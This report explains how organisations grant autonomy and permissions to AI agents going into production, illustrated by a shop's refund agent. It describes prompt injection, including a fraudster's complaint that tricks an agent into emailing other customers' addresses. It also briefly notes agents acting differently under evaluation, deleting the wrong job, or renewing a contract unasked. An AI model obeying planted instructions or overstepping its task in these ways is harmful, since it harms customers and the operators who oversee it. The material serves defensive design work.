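# Which autonomous AI agents should qualify for production, and on what evidence

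## What is decided when an AI agent goes into production

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database query, a payment system or a command line. An agent is in production when it works on live systems with real data and real users. Before that, its developers run it in a test environment, where its mistakes have no effect outside the test.

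Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a graphics card arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the shop's returns policy, and either refunds the customer, refuses, or passes the case to a member of staff. It can make ordinary mistakes, such as paying someone who never returned the card or refusing someone the shop owes money, and less ordinary ones, such as following an instruction that a fraudster has planted in the complaint.

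Before the agent goes live, the shop's owner has to decide which class it belongs to, which determines what it may access or change and when a person has to step in. She also has to decide what results it must show, including how many past refund cases it must decide correctly and whether a single unauthorised payment in testing rules it out. Finally, she needs a rule for changing its permissions, because somebody will eventually want it to pay larger refunds, and it will eventually make a bad mistake. The three decisions depend on one another. For example, an agent that can only look up orders needs much less evidence than one that can move money.

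### Authority, autonomy and capability

An agent's authority is the data, tools and actions its owner permits it to use. For the refund agent, that might be the order database, the returns policy and the payment system up to a set amount. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person's involvement. Its capability is how well it does the work, for example the share of refund cases it decides correctly.

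It is natural to suppose that autonomy simply follows capability, so that better agents get to work alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is instead a design decision. They take one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) and describe five versions of it, which differ in the role they leave to the user:

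- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and does the work. The agent helps when called on, say by suggesting search terms or summarising a report.
- **Collaborator (L2).** User and agent divide up a shared plan, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does most of the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but cannot take control.
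- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer (L5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

The model is equally able in all five. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, takes a similar view from the engineering side, treating autonomy as a setting of the harness (the software around the model) that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. So the shop could let its agent answer "where is my parcel?" alone but make it wait for a person's approval before it pays anyone.

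Feng and colleagues use the term "agency" for roughly what this report calls authority. They define it as an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user about everything has high agency and low autonomy. The terms aren't equivalent, because agency concerns what the software is able to do, while authority concerns what its owner permits. Owners can also grant permissions without meaning to. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. If the refund agent holds a payment key with no upper limit, it has the authority to refund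 $10,000, even if nobody meant it to.

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop for computer parts. As of December 2025, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. One task was to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". A customer had written that his son used his card without permission, that the package had just shown up, and that he wanted a refund. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but did not flag it as a return. The 40% figure describes 2025 models and is not a current failure rate, but it illustrates why the owner can't make the first decision on capability alone. A model with these failures would be tolerable as a search aid for support staff but reckless to use for paying refunds without supervision.

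Feng and colleagues somewhat overstate the separation between autonomy and capability. They propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", which adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes some threshold of accuracy, then assigns a level based on how much help it needed. A weak agent cannot reach L5 on this measure, whatever its developers intended, so the measure depends partly on capability. Their claim is defensible if it means that an owner chooses how much autonomy to grant, but the agent's capability limits how much she can sensibly grant.

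### Two ladders that measure different things

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) proposes its own four-level ladder. At the first level, Observe, an agent can only read defined data sources, and only the person who asked sees the output. At Advise, it still only reads, but it produces drafts and recommendations, which people review and carry out by hand. At Act with Approval, it can write data, send messages or change configurations, provided a person approves every action. At Act Autonomously, it works within guardrails, and people review exceptions, logs and overall outcomes.

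Gartner recommends more controls at each higher level. Observe needs little more than scoped data access, logging and basic tests. Advise adds accuracy tests and user training, because people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much. Act with Approval calls for strong security testing, audit trails and an incident plan. Act Autonomously calls for continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and circuit breakers that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

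Gartner argues for such a ladder by warning against governing all agents alike. Heavy controls on simple agents slow delivery and push staff to build tools outside the rules, while light controls on autonomous agents leave security and compliance risks open. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident in production. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its announcement gives no data behind the number, but its argument against uniform controls is sound enough without the forecast.

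The table places several versions of the refund agent on both ladders. The placements follow from the definitions; neither Gartner nor Feng and colleagues discuss this agent.

| Version of the refund agent | Gartner's level | User's role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order when a support worker asks | Observe | Operator (L1) |
| Reads the day's tickets every night and leaves the manager a summary, with no way for her to steer it | Observe | Observer (L5) |
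| Drafts a decision and consults the worker on doubtful points; the worker enters the refund | Advise | Consultant (L3) |
| Helps a worker who directs each step, and issues a refund when the worker confirms it | Act with Approval | Operator (L1) |
| Works through the queue alone and pauses only to have each refund confirmed | Act with Approval | Approver (L4) |
| Pays refunds under $50 alone and passes the rest to a person | Act Autonomously | Approver (L4) |
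| Pays every refund within its cap; people can only read the log or shut it off | Act Autonomously | Observer (L5) |

The nightly summariser runs with no one involved but can't change anything, so it ranks highest on autonomy and lowest on what it can change. The agent that a worker directs step by step is the opposite case, because it can move money but has almost no autonomy. "Approval" also has two meanings. In Gartner's scheme, a person approves every action. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent contacts an approver only when it is blocked or the action is consequential, which is why they rank that role one step short of full autonomy.

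Gartner's ladder combines autonomy with scope. CIO's *Many autonomous agents doomed by governance failures* (2026) quotes Shiva Varma, the Gartner analyst behind the scheme, as saying that organisations must assess the two separately. By scope he means the breadth of data, systems and permissions an agent can access. According to CIO, he regards the four levels as a ranking of autonomy only. But the step from Advise to Act with Approval takes the agent from reading to writing, which changes its permissions. Only the last step, which removes approval of each action, changes only human involvement. Feng and colleagues' ladder ranks human involvement throughout and does not cover what the agent can access.

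In this report, an eligibility class is a group of agents with similar authority and autonomy that an organisation admits to production under the same conditions. For example, a read-only refund agent can retrieve orders but can't change anything. A sandboxed agent runs in an isolated environment with restricted files, network access and credentials, perhaps using a copy of the order database. A rate-limited agent can pay refunds up to a daily limit, such as 40 refunds or $2,000. An approval-gated agent pays only after a person has approved the payment. A bounded agent pays without approval within a scope the owner has set in advance, such as purchases under $50 from the past month, and escalates everything else. These classes overlap, and a cautious shop might want an agent that is both rate-limited and approval-gated.

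### What organisations actually run

Most of the detailed evidence on working agents shows them under close human control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems (14 in production, 6 in pilot) and a survey of people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. The survey received 306 valid responses, but the main findings rest on the 86 that described a system in production or pilot, and each question had fewer than 86 answers. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said fewer than five.

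The interviews show how teams arrive at such numbers. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks beforehand. An insurance agent, for example, always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, and has freedom only within each subtask. The only agent allowed to explore without constraints works in a sandbox. Teams also limited agents' permissions. One agent for engineers who keep systems running can write bug reports but cannot modify production. Another inherits the access rights of the employee using it. The builders worried most about reliability, and to get it they gave up some of what the agents could do.

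The teams deployed their agents without much formal testing. Three quarters of those interviewed had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered about evaluation methods, 74% had humans checking outputs.

The step count is less reassuring than it looks because it measures an agent's autonomy but not its authority. A refund agent that reads a complaint, finds the order and pays the customer has taken three steps, and would count among the tightly supervised 47% if a person checked on it afterwards. The sample also leans towards Pan and colleagues' professional networks, and they ask readers to treat the figures as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment rather than as fixed estimates of prevalence.

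Products on the market allow much more autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents, based on public documents rather than tests. Browser agents operated at L4 to L5. On enterprise platforms, a person configures the agent step by step, at L1 or L2, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed database record with nobody involved. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for instance, requires approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it. This difference between setup and operation matters for the refund case because an owner who remembers supervising the setup closely may overestimate how much supervision the agent gets once it is running.

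Unlike surveys, usage data record what people did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that, in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These percentages are rough, because Anthropic's own model Claude made the classifications and the data cover one provider. The data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are more relevant to design. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Its longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth across model releases, without a jump at each new model. Experience and habit evidently affect autonomy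 too, as one would expect if Feng and colleagues are broadly right.

Surveys from later in 2026 give a mixed picture of how much autonomy organizations allow agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% of its respondents use agents at work, up from 31% a year before, while 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. PYMNTS, a business news and research outlet, reported in November that 78% of large US companies would limit agents to reading company directories. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), published the same month, described a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said that their AI can act on its own. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that, among 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% let agents make or approve material decisions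 and 21% let them initiate financial transactions, as the refund agent would.

These figures shouldn't be averaged, because some of the questions concern what executives would allow and others what their organisations do, and permission to read a directory is very specific. EY's figures suggest a simpler way to reconcile them, which is that many organisations run several classes of agent at once and are cautious about some of them. Of the organisations EY surveyed, 83% use agents for low-risk internal tasks and 60% for customer-facing ones, so at least 43% must do both.

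Some organisations may also be growing more cautious about letting agents change production systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on a VentureBeat survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August, 56% allowed some production changes on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Two survey waves a month apart are too few to establish a trend, and the figures combine current practice with plans. But the survey covers the decision on which the main schools of thought disagree, which is whether to allow production changes without human review.

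### Four answers

One view is that an owner should decide which agents to admit based on what they can access, because she can limit the damage from a bad action even when she can't predict it. A second is that a person should approve every consequential action, because a technical limit can't distinguish a proper $40 refund from an improper one. A third is that an agent should have to pass a full evaluation before release, perhaps by an outside body, as in the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. A fourth is that an agent should start with narrow permissions and get broader ones as it builds a record in live work.

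Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and an owner can combine them. Their holders disagree about matters of fact, including whether read-only access, sandboxes and rate limits work, even against someone trying to get round them, and whether a person who approves two hundred refunds a day still reads them. They also disagree about how well test results predict behaviour in production, and how many trials it takes to show that a low failure rate isn't luck. A further difficulty for the fourth view is that if the refund agent has paid five hundred small refunds correctly, it's far from clear how much evidence that is about the first large one.

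## The case for admitting agents by what they can reach

The owner of the online shop can list what her refund agent is able to do: which records its credentials open, how much the payment system will let it pay, and whom it can write to. She can't list in advance the mistakes it will make, because it reads free text from strangers, chooses its own steps, and may treat the same complaint differently on two occasions. People who would admit agents by what they can reach therefore start with the agent's permissions. They work out the worst thing it could do with them and admit it only if the shop could bear the result, treating its score on past refund cases as secondary.

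The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains much of the argument. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published this joint guidance in May 2026. They hold that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they have little confidence in testing as a substitute for limiting those privileges. They write that current security evaluations can give different results after small changes of wording and only partly capture real deployment conditions. Agents may also behave differently while being evaluated. Until evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

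Permissions are easier to verify than behavior. A technician can check whether a database account can alter an order, and the answer doesn't depend on how a customer phrased a complaint. A test score covers only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test, but a limit in the payment system holds whether a bad refund came from an agent misreading the policy, following a fraudster's planted instruction or developing a fault after a model update.

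Fraud makes the average over test cases an even poorer guide to the loss. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment in one test case out of a thousand, the shop might accept that rate with honest customers. But a fraudster who discovers the wording that triggers the payment can send it a hundred times in an afternoon.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three useful terms for describing the worst case. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible when the controls are working. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential thing it can bring about before another person or system must make an independent decision. If the refund agent can pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, its maximum completed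 effect is the total it can refund before a limit or a person stops it.

A critic might object that by this standard no shop would hire a bookkeeper, because a bookkeeper could empty its account. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, partly answers this objection by arguing that agents lack the legal status, moral responsibility and concern for reputation that restrain employees, and that governance has to compensate. This justifies tighter limits for agents than for staff, but it doesn't justify ignoring how likely the worst case is, and few advocates of limits go that far. The Forum uses an agent's potential for harm to decide how much test evidence to require, which is a milder and more defensible position than disregarding tests.

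### Limits outside the model

An instruction does not limit what an agent is able to do. If the owner writes in the agent's prompt that it must never refund more than $50, it will usually comply, but it may misread a case, or a customer may talk it into an exception. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits, which follow fixed rules. An organisation should make a tool impossible for the agent to call rather than tell the agent not to use it. OpenAI also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce a payment threshold.

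A read-only agent gets credentials that let it query the database but not change it, so an attempt to mark an order as refunded returns an error. This prevents changes to the records but doesn't keep them private, and OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone. So how much an agent can read also needs a limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An agent can also lose its read-only status without anyone deciding it should, because an update may add a write action to a connector that previously could only read. OpenAI's remedy is to keep new actions off until their owner has reviewed them.

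A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call, and the software between the agent and its tools refuses every other call. The refund agent's list might contain tools to look up an order, read the returns policy and issue a refund. How much the list restricts the agent depends on what each tool can do. Approving the shop's whole ticket system, for instance, would let the agent administer it as well as search it. Some tools are so general that listing them restricts almost nothing. As IMDA notes, an agent that controls a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with them.

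Command lines pose a similar problem. One of IMDA's case studies concerns CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A developer has approved a command that fetches a documentation page. A later command starts the same way but adds a second command that writes a file. An approved list that checks only how a command begins would allow both, but CodeBuddy's monitoring can require new approval for the longer one.

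Most permissions are standing permissions, so the agent keeps them even when no customer is waiting. The alternative is to issue credentials for each task. In OpenAI's description, each request creates a task token tied to the agent and to whoever started the work. The agent's software exchanges the token for a narrower, short-lived credential that covers one resource and one action. The refund agent might be allowed to refund up to $50 on order 4417 within the next five minutes, so a thief who stole that credential would gain very little.

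Limiting each credential to one order protects the shop less if the agent can choose any order, because a fraudster can mislead it into requesting the wrong credential. The shop is safer if its ticket system, which knows who the customer is, sets the order number before the agent reads the complaint. The system must also check permission at every request. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over the agent's scheduling component uses those stored decisions to reach account-management functions, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

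Even with short-lived credentials, an agent still needs a way to be stopped. Stopping it requires both halting its task and revoking its token, because halting the task may leave the token valid at another service, and OpenAI warns that revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way.

### Two meanings of "sandboxed"

People use "sandboxed" in two senses. In one, the agent runs outside production, working on invented or copied orders and calling a simulated payment system, so nothing it does reaches a customer. The World Economic Forum recommends this kind of sandbox, an environment that mirrors production but prevents irreversible actions. Teams use it to rehearse tool failures, attacks, escalation and rollback before release. The Forum concedes that no such environment fully reproduces the complexity of production.

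In the other situation, the agent works for real customers inside an enclosure. File restrictions let it open only its own working folder on the server. Network restrictions let it contact only a few named destinations. Credential restrictions keep the passwords and keys of other systems out of its reach. Each restriction covers gaps in the others. If the network were open, for example, the agent could send out anything it could read, and if a payment key were left inside the enclosure, the agent could misuse a destination that the network rules allow.

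The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sandboxes for testing before production, and they also list sandboxing among the ways to restrict an agent during a phased deployment. An owner who hears that a vendor's agent is sandboxed should therefore ask whether it has ever handled a live order. If it has handled only invented orders, she has learned something about the vendor's testing but not how the agent will be confined in her shop. She should also ask what confines the agent, because OpenAI cautions that the software harness around the model does not provide isolation by itself.

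An agent doing live work must be able to act outside its sandbox in some way, or it would be useless. The refund agent might be permitted a single call, which refunds a given order by a given amount. If a customer sends a malicious attachment, the sandbox stops it from reading other files on the server or spreading to neighbouring systems. The sandbox doesn't limit refunds made through the permitted call, so those need a cap.

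### The most a capped agent can lose

For a rate-limited agent, the owner can calculate the worst case:

maximum loss = actions per hour × cap per action × hours to detection

If the payment system lets the agent pay 60 refunds an hour at up to $50 each, and nobody notices a problem for four hours, the shop can lose 60 × $50 × 4 = $12,000. This is an upper bound, since some of the refunds would probably be genuine.

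Halving any of the three numbers halves the maximum loss, but some are easier to reduce than others. Suppose the shop has never paid more than 12 small refunds in an hour. It can then lower the hourly limit from 60 to 15 without delaying any customers, which reduces the maximum loss to $3,000. The owner could get the same result by cutting the cap per refund to $12.50, but staff would then have to handle nearly every refund. She could also get it through faster detection, but someone would have to notice the problem within an hour, at any time of day. The hourly limit is the easiest to reduce until it reaches what the shop needs in its busiest hour. Below that, customers have to wait.

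Detection time is also the least dependable of the three. The payment system enforces the other two, but the four hours are an estimate of how soon someone will notice a problem. If the problem starts at six in the evening and nobody looks until eight the next morning, the original settings allow a loss of $42,000.

A cap on the daily total removes most of this dependence. With a limit of $2,000 a day, an agent that pays $50 every minute stops after 40 minutes, whether or not anyone has noticed. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can spend $4,000 in one night. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a similar arrangement for payroll in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a signed authorisation that caps the whole bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each of the agent's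 actions against the authorisation and blocks any that fall outside it. This is the company's own account of its system. A cap on the total also can't by itself ensure that the right employees get the money.

A cap can allow larger losses than the owner expects. If it applies to each running copy of the agent, five copies can lose five times as much, and some agent systems create additional agents as they work. The cap should therefore apply to the shop's refund account. An agent limited to $50 per payment can still refund $200 on one order in four payments, unless the payment system also limits the total per order.

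The formula also treats speed and detection time as independent, which they often aren't. An agent that suddenly pays 60 refunds an hour attracts attention, but one that pays a single bad $50 refund every hour may not. Over a 30-day month, that slower failure would cost the shop $36,000, three times the loss in the original example. Hourly caps protect well against fast failures, but the shop needs to check a sample of paid refunds to catch slow ones.

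The arithmetic fails when harm doesn't build up evenly from one action to the next. A limit of one database deletion an hour doesn't help if the first deletion removes every order. Similarly, a single query can disclose 50,000 customers' addresses, and the shop can't undo that. An action can also lengthen detection time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent with broad write access that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, deleting records that might have exposed the attack.

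A payment within the agent's cap can also do harm beyond the money spent. In an OpenAI example, an agent that processes invoices sees that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the price may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. For these kinds of actions, it often makes sense to withhold the permission or require a person to approve each use.

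### Permissions in combination

Permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching the data and sending it out.

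The trick works because the owner's instructions, the customer's complaint and the contents of any web page all reach the language model as one sequence of text, and the model can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker therefore only has to put instructions where the agent will read them. Willison named this attack prompt injection. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. The vendors mostly fixed each case by closing the route the data took out. But the possible routes are almost limitless, because any web request can carry data, including a request to load an image.

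Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of such attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) converts the warning into a condition for letting agents work alone. It concerns three properties:

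- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these three properties. If it needs all three, it must not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. An agent can switch to a different pair partway through, for example by browsing the web first and then losing all outside communication before it opens internal records. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's warning about data theft because property C includes changing things. Paying a refund therefore counts even if the agent sends no message.

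Suppose a support agent reads customers' complaints, has read-only access to the order database, and can email replies. It has all three properties, even though its database credentials suggest that it belongs in the safest class. A fraudster submits a complaint that ends with an instruction to find recent buyers of expensive graphics cards and include their names and addresses in the reply. The agent reads the complaint, runs a query that its credentials allow, and emails the results to the fraudster. Neither read-only credentials nor a refund cap would prevent this leak, because it changes no records and moves no money.

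The owner has to remove or narrow one of the properties. For an email assistant, Meta suggests letting it write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Restricting recipients won't help the shop, because the fraudster is the customer and the reply is supposed to go to him. The agent also can't handle complaints without reading untrusted text. The most promising change is to limit the agent's credential to the orders of the customer who is writing, so that a fraudster who tricks the agent gets only his own address. Strictly speaking, the agent still has all three properties, but the only private data it can reach belongs to the person who might steal it. The shop does need to verify who that person is.

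Another solution is to divide the properties between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator roles. In the shop, the Reader would see the complaint but have no access to payments. It would pass on an order number, an amount and a reason code. The Actuator could pay refunds but would never see the complaint, and the Orchestrator would coordinate the two. If the Reader passed on free text, that text could contain the fraudster's instructions, which is why IMDA advises that agents communicate in fixed formats. A misled Reader could still propose the wrong amount, so the Actuator needs its own refund cap.

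The World Economic Forum also proposes that when one agent in such a chain calls another, the called agent may use only the permissions that both hold. Under that rule, the Reader could not get a refund paid by calling the Actuator directly, because the Reader has no payment permission. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted agent to act for them. The Orchestrator must then hold payment permission itself, so the owner should keep untrusted text away from it as well.

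Satisfying the Rule of Two is not enough for admission. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems with as little human intervention as possible. The agent complies because it reads only material from trusted authors, but the rule doesn't limit how much it could break by accident.

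### Which tasks qualify

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would exclude Meta's coding agent. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this guidance also excludes the refund agent, because it reads customers' names, addresses and purchases. It would probably also exclude many of the customer service agents that IMDA says are already changing the workplace.

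Yet the agencies' guidance also contains detailed controls for high-impact actions, including credentials issued at the moment of use and prior human approval. Those controls would have little purpose if agents never took such actions, so the agencies more plausibly mean that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks. They recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation starts with limited access, increases access and autonomy as continuous evaluation supports it, and withdraws them after failures. On this reading, an organisation decides whether to admit an agent by what it can reach, then adjusts its access and autonomy according to its record.

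Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, grades tasks by the severity and probability of possible harm instead of setting a single threshold. Severity depends on the scope of the agent's actions, including whether it can write as well as read, and on whether anyone can easily reverse them. A meeting is easy to reschedule, but an email to a customer is hard to recall. Autonomy affects probability, because an agent that plans its own workflow is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. Access to external systems affects both severity and probability, because it can let data leak out and attackers get in.

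Giving an agent a lower grade for following a set procedure departs from pure worst-case reasoning, because two agents with identical permissions can then receive different grades. The lower grade is reasonable if software enforces the sequence of steps. If the procedure exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent may not follow it, so an owner who cares about the worst case should give the procedure little weight.

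Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI automation, contributed a worked example to the framework. It scored every type of request to its own IT help desk on how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, fell into a tier that the agent resolves without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

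The three questions are good, but one of the answers is doubtful. Dayos classes everything in its lowest tier as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever he read in the meantime. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets biweekly, and could find such a mistake days later or miss it entirely. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate.

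Once the owner has decided what the agent may do, she needs to write it down in a form engineers can enforce. The World Economic Forum proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It covers reading, writing, external communication, data exports, financial actions, identity changes and resource use, and marks each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For every consequential action, it records why the action matters, whether it is reversible, what check it must pass, who approves it and where to escalate problems. The design is complete only when each boundary has a technical enforcement point. A profile belongs to one deployment, so an agent that works in two departments needs two profiles.

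For the refund agent, the central part might look like this. The entries are illustrative and are not the Forum's.

| Action | Status | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders of the customer who is writing | Permitted | Credential issued for that ticket |
| Reply to that customer | Permitted | Mail system, which accepts no other recipient |
| Refund up to $50 | Permitted, up to 15 an hour and $2,000 a day | Payment system |
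| Refund more than $50 | Conditional on a staff member's approval | Payment system |
| Export data or change permissions | Prohibited | The agent has neither the tool nor the credential |

The Forum based its playbook on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and it reports no comparison of incidents between organisations that use such profiles and those that don't. The format's practical merit is easier to judge, because the last column shows which limits are written down but not enforced. An owner who can't fill it in for a row shouldn't yet grant that permission.

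## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund on a graphics card that he says arrived broken, but attaches a photograph of a different model. The payment system checks only the amount, so it would allow the refund. A support worker who saw the photograph first could refuse the request.

An agent can make this kind of mistake without exceeding its permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples adapted from an internal log of incidents with the company's coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague. The agent was using a permission it plausibly needed. The user knew which job to cancel and could have caught the mistake in seconds.

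Sometimes people work out what they want only when they see the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's idea of a correct answer shifted as they used an agent that browses the web and handles files. It concludes that human review will probably remain critical even as models improve. Similarly, the shop's owner might decide, on reading a particular complaint, that a customer of ten years should get his money back whatever the policy says, and she could hardly have written that case into a test beforehand.

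Approval also makes a named employee responsible for each payment. If an agent issues a refund alone, the owner can find out who configured the agent, but nobody decided on that refund. An employee who approved it can explain the decision to an angry customer and has a reason to take care over the next one.

The timing of approval matters most when an action can't be undone. An audit a week later is soon enough for a mislabelled ticket, but too late for a deleted order database. In the Anthropic usage data described earlier, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would interrupt very little work. Even the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who rely mainly on limits, want approval for such actions.

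### The argument against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes the view furthest. It begins by ranking systems by how much the AI model controls. At the first and lowest level, a program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote, and at the third it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, using functions that people supplied. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. The refund agent is at the fourth level.

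"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how handing more control to AI agents affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, such as assistance and efficiency. But errors compound over many steps, breaches of privacy and security become more likely, and actions that are harmless individually can combine to cause harm. The paper treats safety risks as the most concerning because they include loss of life.

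Agents at the fifth level pose a further danger because they write their own code. They can cause breaches that no developer foresaw, and might override human control altogether. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset the added danger, and conclude that people should always keep some control, including the ability to say "no". They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

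It's not clear how much this rules out. Their text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits that condition. Under the table's definition, they would prohibit any coding agent that writes and runs a script, even in a sandbox. The claim is much easier to accept if the condition applies, but then it excludes few agents that an owner would knowingly put into production. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, draw the line at AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, and they refuse to put a time limit on their position. Neither definition covers an agent that pays refunds under $50 by itself.

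Risk rises with an agent's autonomy, but so do some of the benefits, so an owner can't decide how much autonomy to allow from the rising risk alone. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, which can show what kinds of harm are possible but not how common they are. Some opponents expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over that too. This seems right, but "some control" could mean anything from approving each payment to holding an off switch.

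Handing over control loses something only if the person would have used it well. In the missile case, people could consult a second warning system. A support worker at the shop who sees only the agent's own account of a refund has no comparable check. The argument therefore supports human approval only where the approver has the means and the time to disagree.

### How an approval gate is built

Designers can require human approval before every action, before a whole plan, or only before actions classed as high-impact. Magentic-UI, the agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets users edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser at any point, and it requires their approval for any action it can't reverse.

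Approving a plan takes less attention than approving each step, but the person agrees before the agent has learned the facts. For example, "Look up the order, apply the returns policy, refund if the claim qualifies" is a good plan whether the customer is honest or a fraudster. The shop therefore needs a person to approve the refund before the agent pays it.

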